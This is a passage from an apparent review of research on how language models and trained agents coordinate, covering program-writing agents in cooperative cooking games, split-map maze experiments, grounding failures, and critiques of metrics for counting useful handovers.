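The newest results come from language models that write programs to play the game. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave a model the rules and asked it to write players that would work with independently written partners. The model could repeatedly test and revise its program, but could test it only against itself. They then paired programs from separate runs that had no access to each other's work. Each cell gives the average score with the agent's own partner, then with a separately made one. Scores can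 be negative because wrong dishes lose points.

| Method | Demo Cook | Grounded Coordination | Test-time convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Training on more states | 170 / 112 | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 |
| Other-play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

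These results are from the simple versions of three layouts. In a wider version of the last one, the programs still scored lower with new partners. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 214 to 177 and Claude Opus 5's from 209 to 120. But the best programs scored much higher than earlier methods on all six layouts. In a version of Yokai where players have to remember the cards, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 with separately written partners, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small earlier sample.

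When Chirra and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six layouts, it couldn't name any of them correctly, which suggests that it hadn't memorized solutions. The programs also worked with those written by other companies' models and on newly designed layouts. It is harder to rule out that the programs coordinated because the models that wrote them are similar. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may choose the same "obvious" plan where two agents trained from scratch would not. People also coordinate through a shared sense of what is obvious, which is useful but may not extend to a partner with a different background.

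Agents can also seem to agree on what is obvious when they don't. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found this using a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or lose 5 points by removing the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also earn the team a point or less by giving up.

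If the players have agreed on a code, using the light earns the team 10 points every time. Otherwise, "on" could mean either animal, and the team averages 0 if Bob guesses at random. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that there was no reason to prefer either meaning, then decided that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it "the natural convention" that "on" means dog.

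Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which told Bob nothing. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-32B, usually chose the safe option. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When both agents received a statement of general principles for coordinating, they consistently took the safe 5 points. That statement is also a shared rule, but it covers how to reason with strangers rather than what a light means.

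Hayler and colleagues mostly tested older models than Chirra and colleagues did, and had them write their programs in a single attempt, without testing or revising them. So it isn't clear how much of the later success came from better models and how much from practice. The tasks also reward different things. In the light game, an agent has to notice that it has no shared code and act accordingly, while in the kitchen, partners have time to observe each other.

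Chirra and colleagues also tried the opposite approach in Hanabi, giving the models a protocol in the form of a written description of conventions that one community of players uses. The resulting programs outplayed earlier zero-shot methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but scored lower than the strongest earlier agents when playing with each other. Using such a program to guide self-play training largely closed this gap, and the combined method also achieved the best scores with the stand-ins for human players from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Models can evidently play by a written agreement, which makes it more important to know whether they can coordinate without one when they have to talk.

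### Half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 language models and mazes drawn in text. Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls. In the paired condition, each agent gets a copy of the map with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents talk until they reach the goal or the limit of 50 turns. They can make only one move at a time, and both have to agree to it.

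Apart from a word to say at the end, the prompt doesn't tell them how to communicate. They can send the whole map or ask about one cell, and can describe moves by coordinates or by direction. A third model reads the conversation and extracts the route, which a program then checks under many possible systems of coordinates. The researchers score progress as

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left from the last valid position. If the route takes eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

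Each model also solved mazes alone, in two conditions. With the *full map*, it saw every cell. With the *split map*, it received both half-hidden copies and had to combine them. The split map helps separate two difficulties that a pair faces at once: the information is in two pieces, and another agent holds one of them. A solo agent with the split map faces only the first. If a model scored 0.95 with the full map, 0.90 with the split map and 0.55 in a pair, combining the maps would account for 0.05 of the loss and having a partner for 0.35.

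Half the models were almost perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with the split map, but nearly all the models did even worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The table gives some of the paired results.

| Model, paired with its copy | Average progress | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
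| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

GPT-5 is nearly an exception. It barely lost performance on ten-by-ten mazes, and its few failures came from notation that the grading program couldn't read. The gap was especially large for small models, such as GPT-5 nano, that were trained to imitate bigger ones. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's low score also comes from grading, because its two copies sometimes decided to explore separately, which the program counted as failure.

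The split map doesn't perfectly isolate how much working with a partner hurts performance. A solo agent plans the whole route in one answer and can review it, while a pair must agree on every step. Some of the loss may come from moving one step at a time, which can make even a lone agent lose its place. Davidson and colleagues show that long conversations are an unlikely cause, since most ended within 20 to 40 short messages. A solo agent that had both half-maps but moved step by step would be a better control.

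### Rows and columns

In one failed conversation, two copies of Grok 3 lacked a shared coordinate system, which an agreed protocol would have supplied. Both start at (1,1) and are trying to reach (5,5). The first gives the row before the column, so when it says that (1,2) is open, it means the cell to the right of the start. The second puts the column first, so it takes (1,2) to be the cell below the start, which is a wall on its map. Neither has said which system it is using, and the start and goal don't reveal the mismatch because their coordinates are the same in both systems. The first agent also misreads its own map and reports (2,1) as open.

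They lack *common ground*, the things both partners know and know that they both know. Psychologists call the work of establishing it *grounding*. One sentence would have been enough here, such as "I give the row first and count from the top left." Like the lever game, the problem has two equally good solutions, but unlike the strangers in that game, these agents could have asked each other which one to use.

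In its first message, the model o3 usually sent its part of the map, explained its coordinates and symbols, gave its position, proposed a move and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols but didn't propose a way to name locations. In a sample of 53 pairings with 50 conversations each, Davidson and colleagues had language models check for grounding steps such as sharing maps and agreeing on the start and goal. Pairings that did more grounding made more progress, with a correlation of 0.69. Agents that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for those that worked out their route as they went, but planning ahead helped only agents that had also done the grounding. Stronger models do more grounding and planning, and the researchers adjusted for strength only roughly, so these figures don't prove that grounding caused the success.

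### Who speaks first

Pairing different models changes the partner as well as removing the protocol. The table shows average progress.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger speaks first | Weaker speaks first | Two of the stronger | Two of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
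| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the first three pairings, the team did better when the stronger model started. The model that speaks first tends to set the style. When GPT-4.1 mini started by discussing only the next move, o3 did much the same instead of sharing its whole map, a better method that it would have used if it had started. The Gemini team did better when the weaker model started, perhaps because Gemini 2.5 Pro writes very short messages. The weaker model explains more, which is a better start for a partner that needs explanations.

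Two copies of the same model don't necessarily coordinate well. Some pairs of different models worked well together even though one of the two did badly with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.86 when Gemini started, higher than either averaged with its own copy.

Davidson and colleagues made use of the opening's effect in a method they call *relay inference*. A strong model talks to a weak one for the first few turns, and then a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message couldn't have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. Starting with two weak models and bringing in o3 later was less effective, and it helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

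Of the study's experiments, relay inference comes closest to restoring a protocol. The opening message told the weak models how to name cells and what to exchange, and they could follow this better than they could have invented it. That supports the sceptic's suspicion about tests that supply the rule, at least for weak models. A more direct test would have run the same pairs with and without one line in the prompt fixing the coordinates. If most of the gap disappeared, that would suggest the models had lacked an agreement, whereas a remaining gap would suggest they had trouble combining their knowledge even with one.

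### Confident misunderstandings

Later models still struggle to establish common ground in some tasks. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts four classic experiments on human teamwork for language models. In one of them, the Map Task, a guide has a map with landmarks and a route, and a follower has a map with only the landmarks. The guide describes the route in text and the follower draws it. After every action, the researchers ask the agents how confident they are that they share an understanding of the task.

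| Model | Route accuracy, drawing hidden from guide | Confidence | Route accuracy, drawing visible to guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

(One passage of the paper describes the drawing as visible from the start, but the analysis treats visibility as the change being tested.)

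Llama 4 was the most confident and got almost the whole route wrong. In one conversation, its guide told the follower to go south to the "stone wall" without checking that the follower could find one. GPT-5.5 was also too confident when the guide couldn't see the drawing. When the guide could see it, the follower made many more corrections and the route was almost perfect. The model could evidently repair misunderstandings once they were visible, but it didn't find them by asking.

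Telling agents to build common ground didn't reliably help. A prompt based on theories of collaboration raised Claude's accuracy from 0.45 to 0.72 with the drawing hidden, but lowered Qwen's from 0.52 to 0.32. In another task, agents had to pool facts to choose the best of several candidates, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one. With short messages, the same prompt lowered the share of correct votes from 100% to 0% for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Every result in that task was zero, one third, two thirds or all, which suggests that very few groups were tested, so these swings may be partly chance. But the researchers also saw agents treat the prompt as a request to be polite, and agree early instead of asking what the others knew.

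Common ground does not ensure cooperation either. In an investment game, agents could put money into a shared fund, which paid the group more, or keep it for a safe private return. Some confirmed to one another that they would all keep it, so the group earned less than it could have even though they understood each other.

### From maps to tools

One objection to using this evidence here is that Hanabi, the mazes and the Map Task divide information rather than tools, and failing to combine two maps is a different problem from failing to pass a pumpkin. Neither agent in a maze can do anything the other can't. The maze does split one permission, since both agents have to approve a move, but a partner that approved everything would satisfy the rule.

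How far the maze results carry over depends on what the division of resources hides from each agent. In Collab-Overcooked, both cooks see both kitchens, and the prompt gives a fixed name for every tool and ingredient, so the cooks can refer to an item without coordinates. They are less likely to misunderstand each other about where something is than about what comes next and when. But in Minecraft, where agents can't see each other's supplies, or on computers where each agent has its own files, they have to agree on names and report what they hold. So does a software team whose members can open different folders. The maze is a fairly close model of these cases, though it leaves out the risk that a wrong handover uses up something the team can't replace.

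CollabSim's Shape Factory comes closer to dividing resources. Each agent can make one shape cheaply but receives orders only for other shapes, and the agents have to arrange their own trades. In the basic version with GPT-5.5 or Claude 4.6 Sonnet, only a third of the agents filled all their orders, and with the other two models none did. In one group of ten, an agent stopped trading near the deadline and made the shapes it needed itself. So agents without a trading protocol can do badly even when they divide production and not just knowledge. But the task doesn't require cooperation, because each agent can make every shape itself at a higher cost.

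A stricter test would keep the two isolated kitchens but remove the request format. The experimenter would pair models from different companies, give each cook different names for the tools, and let them make requests in their own words. Some pairs would also get a short written agreement on names and requests. If those pairs did much better, the agreement would account for a good part of their success. If they did no better, either the agents could reach an agreement on their own or something other than the lack of one was holding them back. The success rate of pairs without the written agreement would help distinguish these explanations.

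## Cooperating when either agent could work alone

In Forced Coordination, the only useful thing the cook with the onions can do is put them within the other cook's reach, so we learn little about what it would do in a kitchen where it could make the soup itself. There it might ignore its partner, offer help that slows the team down, or walk past an onion that its partner has put out for it. Resource isolation can't reveal these habits because neither cook can choose to work alone.

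Experiments with chimpanzees and human children suggest that a test requiring a partner could miss a difference in how much they prefer to cooperate, since both might pass it. Chimpanzees will open a door for a partner they need, and they favor the more effective of two partners, according to *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*. But when they can get an equal reward alone or with a partner, they choose each option equally often, while children prefer to work together.

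The children's preference isn't universal. In *Cultural variation in young children's social motivation for peer collaboration*, German children preferred to work with a partner, but older Ovambo children and Hai||om children of all ages tested preferred to work alone. Children in all three groups still showed more positive emotion when they got a reward together, so a child who chooses to work alone may still get something out of cooperating.

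Being able to act alone also affects whether an animal asks for help. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees asked people to join in only after learning that they couldn't solve the task alone. Isolation may therefore lead an agent to make requests that it wouldn't make in an open kitchen.

When either agent could do the task alone, the score by itself can't show that they cooperated, so researchers have to examine what each agent did.

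### Counting useful handovers

Biswas and colleagues count cases of *constructive interdependence*, in which one agent's action makes the other's possible and the result contributes to the goal. They describe the game in STRIPS, a standard planning notation that lists what must be true before each action (pre) and what becomes true after it (add). Suppose cook j puts an onion on the counter, and cook i picks it up some timesteps later:

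add(aⱼ) = {onion-on-counter}

pre(aᵢ) = {onion-on-counter}

The two actions are interdependent because add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ), which means the second cook needed what the first cook brought about. The pair is also constructive if the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves instead of just going back and forth.

| What happens to the onion | How it counts |
|---|---|
| The second cook picks it up and puts it in a soup that the team serves | Constructive |
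| The second cook picks it up, but it never reaches a served soup | Not constructive |
| The second cook puts it back and the first cook takes it again | Not constructive |
| Nobody picks it up | An untaken offer |

An object may return to the giver if its state has changed. For example, handing over an empty dish and getting it back full of soup does not count as a loop.

### A partner that keeps offering onions

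Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, none of which is a language model. Each agent's designers first created a varied population of artificial partners, then trained the agent with partners from that population to prepare it for unfamiliar ones. The training rewarded the agents mainly for serving soup.

The first test took place in Counter Circuit, the long loop where either cook can make and serve soup alone, but passing onions over the counter saves a walk. A scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter. The agent could cook those onions and serve the soup, or fetch its own onions. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

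| Agent | Reward | Constructive interdependence | The same count if both had followed the plan | Offers untaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36.0 | 0.60 | 4.43 | 89% |
| MEP | 43.3 | 0.83 | 6.59 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

COLE and MEP served some soup but made little use of the onions their partner put out. Their scripted partner kept making the same offer, so this is fairly good evidence that they failed to take it up. COLE could use the counter, since it earned 120 points with a count of 10.23 when paired with a copy of itself in the same kitchen. Like the Hanabi agents that did far worse in mixed pairs, it may have learned a habit that worked only with partners who shared it.

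The results for HSP and FCP are harder to interpret. One cook can finish a soup in this layout, so an agent that only preferred to work alone should still have served something, but these two served nothing. The scripted partner may have got in their way, or created situations their training hadn't covered, which Gessler and colleagues found to be a common cause of failure in Overcooked. Their 100% therefore looks more like a general breakdown than a refusal to cooperate.

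### The same agents with people

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot study, to play with the agents in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. An "offer" here is any object the person put on the counter that the agent could have picked up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive interdependence | Offers untaken | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive interdependence | Offers untaken |
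|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

COLE's teams earned more reward in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination but showed only a sixth as much constructive interdependence. Across games, reward and interdependence were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable measure of cooperation only when the task requires agents to cooperate.

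The first half of that conclusion is true almost by construction. In Forced Coordination, every soup takes at least four handovers, so at the usual 20 points per soup, a team that earns R points must have made at least

4 × R / 20 = R / 5

useful handovers. For the four agents in the table, this gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the averages that Biswas and colleagues measured. In this kitchen, the average count adds practically nothing to the score. It confirms that the handovers took place, but two cooks who treated each other as kitchen equipment would have produced the same number.

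The formula also reveals some measurement error. In simulated games of Forced Coordination, COLE earned 200 points when playing with a copy of itself. That score takes at least 40 useful handovers, but the program counted only 30.43 constructive handovers and 6.83 non-constructive ones, so it must have missed some useful handovers or misclassified them.

Most teams in Counter Circuit made so few handovers that chance could easily hide a benefit, so the weak correlation there doesn't show that handovers were useless. The study also has no games between two people, which would have shown how often willing partners pass onions in this layout.

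### Was it an offer?

The agents didn't take 37% to 41% of offers even in Forced Coordination, where the team can't serve anything unless somebody picks things up from the counter. Few of these could have been refusals. A person may have put out a fourth onion when the pot needed only three, put down a dish to free their hands, or run out of time. The program counts all of these as offers because it can't detect why someone put an object down.

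This gives a baseline for Counter Circuit. COLE left 70% of offers untaken there, about 32 percentage points more than in the layout where it depended on its partner, and FCP left 98%, about 62 points more. The baseline is rough because people may have more reasons to put things down in an open kitchen, but the difference between the layouts is still better evidence of ignored offers than the 70% or 98% alone.

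The players' own impressions were more favorable. In the appendix to the extended version, Biswas and colleagues report that people in Counter Circuit gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work with it, and 3.31 to the statement that it had tried to work with them. Both were significantly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely on self-reports, which is reasonable because people may rate a partner as cooperative for soup it made by itself. But players may also have noticed cooperation that a count of handovers leaves out, such as stepping aside or starting on the second pot.

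### Optional help between language models

*Beyond Task Success* adds layouts to Collab-Overcooked in which either cook can finish alone, so the only reason to cooperate is efficiency.

The evaluation tests whether successful teams avoid redundant actions, respond to each other in time, send useful messages and still perform well when the partner changes. It combines a measure of interdependence with an audit of each run's record to see what the messages led to. Models from three families played in different pairings and roles.

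Teams with high task success often took redundant actions, answered requests late or not at all, and needed corrections from the validator. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Davidson and colleagues found a similar effect in their mazes, where the order of speaking changed how well a pair did. A cooperation score from one pairing therefore may not describe either model in general. Prompting agents to reason about their partner's beliefs and intentions improved some measures but didn't reliably remove the problems.

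Some of these faults are better evidence about cooperation than others. Even a cook working alone could give a tool the wrong name and need correcting. An unmet request also means something different once the kitchen is open. If Bob asks for a pumpkin and then notices one within reach, Alice is right to drop the request and do something else, whereas in the isolated kitchen Bob would still be waiting for it.

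### When help is worth its cost

An agent that always helps isn't necessarily a good partner. Biswas and colleagues describe an imaginary rescue in which a nurse needs 20 timesteps to treat a victim, or 100 if the room is on fire. If a firefighter can put the fire out in 30 timesteps and the nurse waits, the victim is treated after 30 + 20 = 50 timesteps instead of 100. If the firefighter is far away and needs 90, waiting would take 110, so the nurse should start at once and the firefighter may be more useful elsewhere.

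Language models have often been unhelpful partners. In the household tasks of *PARTNR* (2024), two people working together finished faster than one, partly because they started in different parts of the house and found the first object sooner. A person working with a language model was slower than a person working alone. One of the models took on 26% of the work, so it looked useful when judged by its contribution, even though the person would have finished sooner without it. Two language models were also slower than one. Newer models may well do better.

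An agent deciding whether to involve others has to judge both its own chance of failing and what the others would add. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) separates these two judgments. The same model attempted 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways: answering directly, correcting itself repeatedly, working as a planner, executor and reviewer, and deliberating as a group. After each direct answer, a model estimated the risk that it was wrong. It rated a wrong answer as riskier than a right one about 88% of the time.

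The same estimate was much less useful for choosing a form of teamwork. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77 for predicting whether any of the extra methods would help, 0.17 for predicting when the three roles would help, and 0.10 for group deliberation. The drop in scores probably overstates the difference in usefulness, because random guessing also scores lower on this scale when the event is rarer. Still, when models chose a method for each problem, cautious ones tended to choose collaboration too seldom, and those that solved more problems often chose it too readily.

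Agents also have to recognize whether to join a partner on a job or leave the partner to do it alone. Yuan and colleagues built a test, DivvyBench, in which some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others count only if all the agents pick the same one at the same time. The agents are copies of one model and can't exchange messages.

In one version, two agents had ten steps to collect eight balls that they had to divide between them. One agent alone would need eight steps. Two agents with the model's randomness switched off never finished, because they kept reaching for the same ball. Labeling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, since the labels didn't determine which balls each should take. Either agent would have done better alone, even though both could do the job and they shared a goal.

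Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped only partly. The predictions were over 90% accurate when both agents had to pick the same target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to divide the targets. An agent that expects its copy to take the red ball switches to the blue one, and the copy may reason the same way, so both may choose blue. Yuan and colleagues did better with a prompt that told each agent to work out from its role and the scene whether to join its partner, divide the targets or take turns. Success across the whole benchmark was 99.6% with this prompt, up from 71.1% with prediction. The prompt supplies a general method for dividing work, so the result partly reflects how well the agents follow a protocol, but they still had to recognize which kind of target they faced.

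### Scoring a team against the task's requirements

Handovers are only one way for agents to depend on each other. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, start from what each job requires of the team. They distinguish four kinds of requirement:

- participation: enough capable agents take part;
- spatial: they are in the right places;
- temporal: they act at the right time;
- dependency: they already have the necessary tools or materials.

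One of their two test environments is MA-Crafter, a grid world where agents gather wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds. The more valuable resources need better tools and more agents. Whenever agents try to collect something, the program computes a violation for each relevant requirement:

v = 1 − min(s, 1)

where s measures how fully the agents met the requirement. If a rock needs two agents nearby and only one is there, s is naturally 1/2, and so is v. The program then averages v over all attempts.

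Yang and colleagues compared teams that never talked, teams whose leader sent directives, and teams whose members spoke in a fixed order. The table shows averages over five runs with GPT-5.4.

| Agents | Communication | Score | Steps completed | Spatial violation | Dependency violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 809 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Leader | 267 | 68 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Fixed order | 182 | 54 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
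| 6 | None | 691 | 68 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Leader | 230 | 46 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 6 | Fixed order | 35 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The silent teams scored highest and broke the most requirements. The six agents that spoke in order never tried to collect anything without the right tools, and they scored 35.

Part of the explanation is that each run had a real-time limit, so every message left less time for acting. The talking teams also earned less per step, though that may be partly because the most valuable resources come late in a run, after the agents have made the tools for them. The violation score covers only the attempts a team makes, so a team that only gathers wood, or attempts very little, can have an almost perfect record.

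Scores varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for the three silent agents was 406), and communication didn't always lower them. Six copies of the weaker GPT-5.4-mini averaged 142 with a leader and 87 without one. The violations are most useful for finding out what went wrong. With three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and a leader, dependency violations rose to 0.57 because, according to the run records, the leader was assigning jobs that the others didn't yet have the tools to do.

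Yang and colleagues used the same requirements to decide when agents should talk. Their program checks the agents' plans, predicts which requirement they will fail to meet, and opens a conversation among the agents working on that job. In one run with GPT-5.4-mini, the first conversation moved the agents from gathering wood to making tools, and they later reached stone and coal. Yang and colleagues report that this method raised scores and reduced violations, but required more messages and more time for decisions.

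### Good plans that need little contact

A team can get a low process score because it has a good plan. Suppose two cooks in Counter Circuit each take one pot and serve three soups, without passing anything. Another pair also serves six soups, but one cook passes all 18 onions to the other over the counter. The pairs did equally well, but the first has a constructive interdependence of 0 and the second has 18. Biswas and colleagues deliberately leave out the first pair's kind of teamwork, called pooled interdependence, in which each partner does a separate share of a common job. But taking one pot each may involve just as much coordination as passing onions, as the agents that kept reaching for the same ball showed. The count alone doesn't show whether two cooks divided the work sensibly or ignored each other.

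The rule against loops can also exclude useful help. In another rescue example, a nurse hands over a medical kit to free their hands, then takes it back to treat the victim. Because the kit returns unchanged, the program would count the handover as a loop. Biswas and colleagues suggest recording that the nurse passed the kit on temporarily, but designers can add such labels only for exceptions they think of.

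These problems become more serious when the measure is also a training target. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of their agents with a reward for constructive interdependence added to the reward for soup. Interdependence rose steadily, while the task reward stayed about the same. They see this as a success because the agents learned to cooperate without losing points. But if passing onions had made the teams more efficient, their scores should have gone up. The agents may have learned to pass onions over the counter whether or not it saved time. The habit could still be valuable with a person who likes to work that way, and repeating the human study with the retrained agents could test this.

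A better test of judgement would vary how many steps a handover saves. An experimenter could build several versions of Counter Circuit, in which walking round with an onion takes between two and twenty steps, and have the scripted partner offer onions in all of them. An agent that understands when help is useful would leave most of the onions on the counter in the smallest kitchen and pick up nearly all of them in the largest. The test would also expose an agent that always or never takes the onions, even if it scored well in a single kitchen. The experimenter could then reverse the roles and see whether the agent puts out onions for a partner with a long walk. Willingness to help would need a separate test, since Yadav and colleagues found that some models held back help even when giving it had no downside for them.
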